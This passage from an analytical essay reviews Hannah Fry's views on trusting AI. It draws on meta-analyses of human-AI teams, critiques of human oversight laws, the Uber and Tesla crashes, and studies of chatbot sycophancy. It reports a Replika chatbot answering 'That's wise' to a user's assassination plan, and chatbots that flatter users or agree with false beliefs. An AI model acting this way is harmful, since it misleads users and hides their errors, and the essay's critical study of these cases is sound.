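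g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. A positive g means that the pair did better. Against people alone, the pairs scored +0.64, a medium to large improvement. Against whichever of the two did better alone, they scored −0.23.

| Experiments | Pair against the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
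|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, too few to establish that human-machine pairs gained in those tasks. The difference in results between creation and decision tasks was still statistically significant.

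The clearest gains came where people were better at the task than the AI. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

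Over-trust alone cannot explain why pairs scored below the machine on hotel reviews, because that happens only when the person spoils more of the machine's answers than they correct. Where people were better than the machine, over-trust could have pulled the pair's score below the person's own, but on average it did not. In these experiments, wrongly overruling the machine seems to have done more harm than over-trusting it, which fits poorly with Fry's emphasis on over-trust.

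The result may not carry over to a hospital ward or a car. People in a short experiment are usually paying attention, and average accuracy counts a misjudged hotel review the same as a fatal dose of insulin. The comparison is also demanding, because it sets the partnership against whichever of the person or the AI scored higher alone. An employer may not know beforehand which is better, and picking the higher of two measured scores slightly overstates how good that one is.

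Vaccaro and colleagues hoped that generative AI would do better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined only generative AI and found much the same pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, human-AI pairs scored +0.53 against people alone. They scored −0.35 against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of this research cannot show employers whether the person added anything.

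AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages, which they acknowledge was too few to measure the agents' accuracy properly. But the main finding agrees with the 2024 result, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies, and that is a reason to take it seriously.

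The first half of Fry's 2024 slogan therefore has good support, since people with AI usually outperform people without it. But where AI alone does better still, an employer who cares only about performance has no reason to keep a person working with it.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues against the idea that a person can make a risky algorithm safe. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the term precisely.

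Green found that most research contradicts the assumption behind these policies. Police in London judged three times as many live facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overruling software that recommended releasing a defendant. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Adding explanations to the software's advice may not help, because in some experiments they made people trust wrong advice more.

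The policies can therefore do harm by making a bad algorithm look safe. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed COMPAS in sentencing on the understanding that judges would use their discretion. If a judge then misses an error, the blame falls on the judge rather than on the officials who bought the software or the company that sold it.

Fry agrees with much of this, and her line "You cannot trust people" could summarize Green's evidence. But her rule is vulnerable because an agency can easily announce that it trusts its staff to overrule the machine. Green wants the agency to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to include that evidence in a written justification for the choice and then win public approval. This goes further than the regulator Fry proposed in 2018, whose experts would have worked behind closed doors.

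Green's remedy also depends on people, since officials and the public could approve a bad system. But they would at least have time to examine the evidence, unlike a police officer looking at a match on a screen. Staff do sometimes catch errors. Green cites an evaluation of child welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the software's mistakes.

### Woods on the neglected error

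The legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods makes the opposite complaint in *Robophobia*. He argues that lawyers and policymakers worry constantly about biased machines but hardly ever about people's bias against machines. He thinks an algorithm, even a flawed one, should be judged by whether it does better than the present method.

One of Woods's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after which the state's governor stopped the test programme. Human drivers were involved in crashes that killed 1,010 people in Arizona that year, and the governor announced no special policy change in response. In medicine, Woods cites studies in which patients preferred a human provider even after researchers told them the human was less effective.

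Some of his evidence is weak. He compares Tesla's figure of one accident per 3.34 million miles, recorded with its semi-autonomous features switched on, to a national figure of one crash per 492,000 miles. Drivers tend to use such features on motorways, where crashes are rarer. A person is also supposed to be supervising, so Tesla's figure is at best evidence for a partnership between driver and car. Patients may also be reasonable to prefer a human doctor if they value being listened to, as Woods accepts.

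The Uber crash also supports Fry. The car's human back-up driver failed to intervene, as Fry would have predicted. Woods sees an overreaction to one machine's error, but both readings can be correct.

Woods admits that people sometimes rely too much on machines, even ones they distrusted at first. His complaint still applies to Fry's 2020 talk, which was almost entirely about over-trust, although she had given rejection equal attention in 2018. The hotel reviews also support him, though people may have overruled good advice because they couldn't recognise it, not because they were prejudiced against machines.

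### A reply from design

Fry's emphasis on design offers a reply to both critics. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the poor average mostly reflects that arrangement. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was positive, at +0.22, but too uncertain to rule out a loss. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better against both standards. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those experiments may have differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

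The evidence for other parts of Fry's design advice is weaker. She had recommended that software display its level of confidence, but in the 2024 analysis this made no significant difference to how well human-machine pairs performed. Explanations made no significant difference either, although in 2026 they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

Without depending on an alert doctor, the software at Peter's hospital could have refused any large insulin order for a patient with no record of diabetes until someone repeated the blood test. Staff would not have to distrust the computer in general, and the computer's decision would not be final. The hospital could try the rule on some wards first and compare insulin errors and delayed treatments there with those elsewhere. The results would give Green evidence before adoption and give Woods a comparison with what doctors already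 do.

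## 2025 and 2026: AI Confidential and trust in chatbots

*AI Confidential with Hannah Fry* is a BBC Two series of three hour-long films about people whose lives AI has changed. It ran from 23 February to 9 March 2026, according to Episode Calendar's *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*. The Open University's *AI Confidential* quotes Fry as saying at a screening that sitting with people "whose lives have genuinely been ruined by the decision of an algorithm" changed how she saw the things she studied. The cases are extreme, as in *Hello World*, so they can show how trust in a machine goes wrong but not how often it does.

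### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had created a chatbot girlfriend, Sarai, with the app Replika. According to the television listing for *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*, the two exchanged 5,000 messages in three weeks. When he wrote that he was going to assassinate the Queen, Sarai replied, "That's wise". The quotation comes from *BBC 2 Series on AI with Hannah Fry* on dooy.info, where Andrew Basden, a retired professor of information systems, transcribed much of the first two episodes. In October 2023, a judge sentenced Chail to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

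This is a different kind of error from Robert Jones's. Jones followed a route his satnav had chosen, whereas Chail, who was obsessed with avenging the Amritsar massacre of 1919, brought his own plan to the chatbot and got approving replies. He was also psychotic, so nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without Sarai. But most friends would have tried to talk him out of it or told someone, and Sarai did neither.

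Eugenia Kuyda, who created Replika, told Fry that its makers were no more to blame than the maker of a knife is for a stabbing, according to The Irish Times' *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry* (2026). The comparison is weak because Replika, unlike a knife, replies to its user, and Kuyda's company designed it to be supportive. She later stepped back from running it after users complained about the effects of deep friendships with chatbots.

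Fry also met Jacob van Lier, a Dutchman in a relationship with a Replika companion that never says no to him. She saw that the relationship had made him happier, but worried that such companions would raise people's expectations of each other. Antony Tan, a 26-year-old Canadian student, had used ChatGPT to work on a moral problem. It told him that he was important and had a mission, and he ended up in hospital, frightened and unsure whether he existed.

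The episode traces this back to ELIZA, a simple program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1966. It mostly rephrased people's statements as questions. Weizenbaum's secretary typed a few exchanges and then asked him to leave the room because the conversation had become personal. People were therefore prone to anthropomorphism, or treating a machine as if it had a human mind, long before chatbots worked well.

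### Rafaela Vasquez and the Uber crash

The second episode returns to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
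| 5.6 seconds before impact | The radar detects Herzberg, who is pushing a bicycle across the road, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The classification keeps changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises a bicycle in the car's path, then waits for one second |
| 0.2 seconds before | The car sounds an alert and starts to slow down |
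| Impact | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |
| 0.7 seconds after | Vasquez brakes |

At about 40 mph, a car travels roughly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and an ordinary driver can stop from that speed in less than 40 metres. The car had time to stop, but each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier positions and could not determine that she was crossing. In Basden's transcription, Fry complains that the software had to identify an object before tracking its movement, although a car needs to avoid a collision whatever is in the way. The software also had no provision for pedestrians outside a crossing, which she calls "the height of negligence".

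Uber's engineers had added the one-second wait to stop the car braking for false alarms. They had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while their software was driving. In both cases they were relying on the safety driver.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her personal phone, which was streaming a television programme. Vasquez told Fry that she was only listening to the programme and had been looking at the car's monitor, which her training allowed for up to five seconds at a time. The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and doing too little about automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system because it usually works.

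The details support that criticism. Vasquez drove the same route repeatedly, on shifts of about three hours, while also entering codes on a screen. Uber had put two people in each car, but cut this to one person five months after its rival Waymo launched a public trial. Robbie Miller, an operations manager who resigned over safety concerns a few days before the crash, said the company wanted to show investors progress and that removing one person from each car was an easy way to do it.

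Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Green had warned that human oversight can shift the blame for a bad system onto the person overseeing it. Vasquez was at fault if the NTSB is right about her phone, but Uber had given her a job that few people could have done reliably, on the evidence since Bainbridge.

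In the episode's other case, a jury divided the blame differently. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a stop sign in Florida at 62 mph while its driver, George McGee, was reaching for a dropped phone. The Tesla hit a parked car, killing a young woman and injuring her boyfriend. The victims' lawyers accepted that McGee was partly responsible, but argued that Tesla's marketing had encouraged him to trust the car too much. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one third responsible, and the company appealed. McGee's over-trust came partly from what Tesla had told its customers, and a better dashboard display would not have corrected that.

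The episode also raises a problem for human-machine partnership. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, and the company says they are involved in 91% fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. If so, removing the driver has worked better than asking one to stand by, and may also work better than the arrangement Fry preferred in 2018, in which a person drives and software is ready to intervene. However, the figure is Waymo's own. Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google DeepMind, and Fry had presented an episode about Waymo for the podcast that Google DeepMind commissions. Her film did include protesters who disable Waymo's cars because they add to traffic and, the protesters say, cannot be ticketed.

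### The Assassin and the Algorithm

The third episode begins with the killing of the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, America's largest health insurer, in New York in December 2024. Luigi Mangione, who was awaiting trial when the episode aired, has pleaded not guilty. According to the BBC's *The Assassin and the Algorithm* (2026), Fry investigates the insurer's alleged use of AI to refuse claims. She meets a widow who says her husband died after an algorithm denied him care, and an insider who was worried about the company's use of AI. She also meets the founder of a business that uses AI to select genetic traits in embryos.

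The BBC presents the algorithm as a "hidden link" to Mangione, the murder suspect, partly because he studied AI at university, which is not evidence of a motive. The allegations about insurance matter more to Fry's argument. Some of them appear in a 2023 lawsuit, in which patients' families say that UnitedHealth used software called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital, then stopped paying when the time was up. According to the suit, patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions.

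People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure cannot be read as the error rate for all refusals. Even so, a right to challenge a decision, one of Fry's main remedies in 2018, does little good if almost nobody uses it. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's prediction. Staff under that instruction might see an error and still have to follow the software. Training them to be more sceptical would not fix this, because management has told them to defer to the prediction.

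### From authority to flattery

Fry's explanation of over-trust had changed by 2026. In 2018, she said that information in a computer took on an "air of authority". With chatbots, she was more worried about flattery and anthropomorphism. She told Science Focus, in *I don’t think it’s that weird*, that if you have an argument and then use AI as a therapist, you are "likely to end up believing only you were right", whereas a human therapist might suggest another point of view. *AI can do some superhuman things but so can forklifts* (Ackerley, 2026), a New Scientist interview, covers people who ended relationships after AI "therapy" or lost money by relying on AI.

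Sycophancy is the technical term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. It damages a partnership by hiding the user's mistakes. Suppose a person and a machine each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be wrong on only about four questions, and the machine will disagree on the person's other 16 errors, which gives the person a reason to look again. If the machine always agrees with its user, all 20 errors go unnoticed. The pathologist and the cancer software did well together because they made different mistakes, and sycophancy removes that advantage.

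In a study published in Science, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading AI systems and found some sycophancy in all of them, as Fortune (2026) reported. The systems endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sycophantic AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do*. This figure is relative, so if people approved of 40 actions in 100, the systems would approve of about 60. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Even when the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the systems took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

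Cheng's team found stronger evidence in experiments than in the forum's verdicts, which are only opinions and may have been too harsh. The team randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to receive either sycophantic or more critical replies about a personal conflict. After a single conversation, people who received the sycophantic replies were more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. People may not act on their stated intentions, but companies have an obvious commercial reason to keep their chatbots sycophantic.

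Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), writing in Nature, showed that a friendly tone can make a model less accurate. They gave five language models extra training to sound warmer, then compared them with the originals on questions with known answers, including medical ones. The warm models' error rates were about seven percentage points higher on average, and about 12 points higher when the user's message expressed sadness. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Models trained to sound cold did not become less accurate, so the warmth was responsible rather than the extra training. This is worrying for apps like Replika, whose users are often lonely or upset.

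Careful users are not necessarily safe either. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical result by Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues, showing that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational person into delusion without saying anything false. In an invented example, five facts support a theory and five count against it. The odds that the theory is true start at 1 to 1. Each supporting fact doubles them and each opposing fact halves them, so all ten facts together leave them unchanged. A user who hears only the five supporting facts, and takes them for a fair sample, arrives at odds of 32 to 1. In Chandra's model, warning users about sycophancy reduced the danger but did not remove it.

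### Who should make a chatbot push back

Fry protects herself by telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic, according to Science Focus. "You need to tell me when I'm wrong. You need to push back," she types. This appears to move the duty of checking from designers to users, as her advice to auditors did in 2024. In 2018, however, she told Nautilus that it was unrealistic to expect the average person to study algorithms well enough to judge them.

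She still seems to hold that view. *AI Isn't as Powerful as We Think*, a summary of her video interview with New Scientist, reports that she thinks changing the design of these systems is the only realistic defence. She also has to repeat her instruction during a conversation, because the chatbot drifts back to agreeing with her.

*Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that her instruction helps less than changing how people phrase things to a chatbot. Models were more sycophantic when a user made a statement than when the user asked a question, and sycophancy rose with how certain the user sounded. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. A company could build that step into its chatbot, which would protect people who had never heard of the problem and people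 like Chail, who is unlikely to have asked Sarai to argue with him.

Telling a chatbot to disagree also doesn't help it identify when the user is wrong. If it objects to good and bad ideas equally often, it will talk people out of some good ones. Designers would have to reward objections that turn out to be correct, which is difficult in a quarrel between partners because the chatbot has only one side's account and there is no known right answer to check its objections against.

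Fry told Science Focus that companies could detect signs during a conversation that a user is distressed or addicted to the AI. The first episode ends with a statement from OpenAI that it had updated ChatGPT in October 2025 to recognise distress better and guide people towards professional care. Fry does not mention the regulator she wanted in 2018 in the Science Focus interview, although the case for one is stronger if customers prefer the product that misleads them.

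### What became of the warning against rejection

Fry still thinks people can be too quick to dismiss machines. Gartner's abstract for one of her talks, published after she moved to Cambridge in 2025, describes both humans and machines as flawed and raises the question of who should be the "ultimate arbiter". When she met Justin Harrison, who sells AI imitations of dead relatives' voices, she expected to disapprove. He made a copy of her voice, and she imagined one last conversation with her father, who had died a few months before. She told Science Focus afterwards that such a service might help people through the worst of their grief, and asked what would happen to lonely people if nobody were allowed to treat an AI as a friend.

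But this is open-mindedness about new products, which is only loosely related to algorithm aversion. In 2018, Fry was talking about people who give up on an accurate machine after one mistake, whereas most of the cases in the series involve people who trusted a machine too much. Waymo would have been a good test of her earlier warning. If its cars are much safer than human drivers, a city that banned them after one death could lose more lives than it saved.

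### Forklifts and AGI

The headline of the New Scientist interview compares AI to forklifts, which can also do superhuman things. Nobody thinks a forklift is wise because it can lift far more than a person, so the comparison is a good answer to anthropomorphism. It also continues her earlier description of AI as computational statistics. It is less helpful as a guide to what AI can do, because a chatbot, unlike a single-purpose forklift, can attempt almost any task that involves language.

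Fry's own forecast was much bolder than the headline. According to New Scientist's description of the video, reproduced in Alan Dix's *videos by others*, she said that AGI was "really not far away at all", if it means AI at least as good as most people at any task on a computer. She expected "seismic changes" within five to ten years. According to the video's summary, she also thought that AI is good at finding unexplored connections within existing knowledge but still needs people for new abstractions. She doubted that an AI which knew everything up to 1900 would come up with general relativity. This doubt is compatible with her forecast, because AGI in this sense only has to match most people, who would not come up with general relativity either.

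However, the distinction between connecting old ideas and forming new ones is a poor guide to which work will need a person. A problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades may need only a connection nobody had noticed, and nobody can tell beforehand which problems are like that.

When a machine supplies the ideas for a mathematical proof, people can still check it line by line, whether or not the chatbot tends to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner can't check the answer that way.
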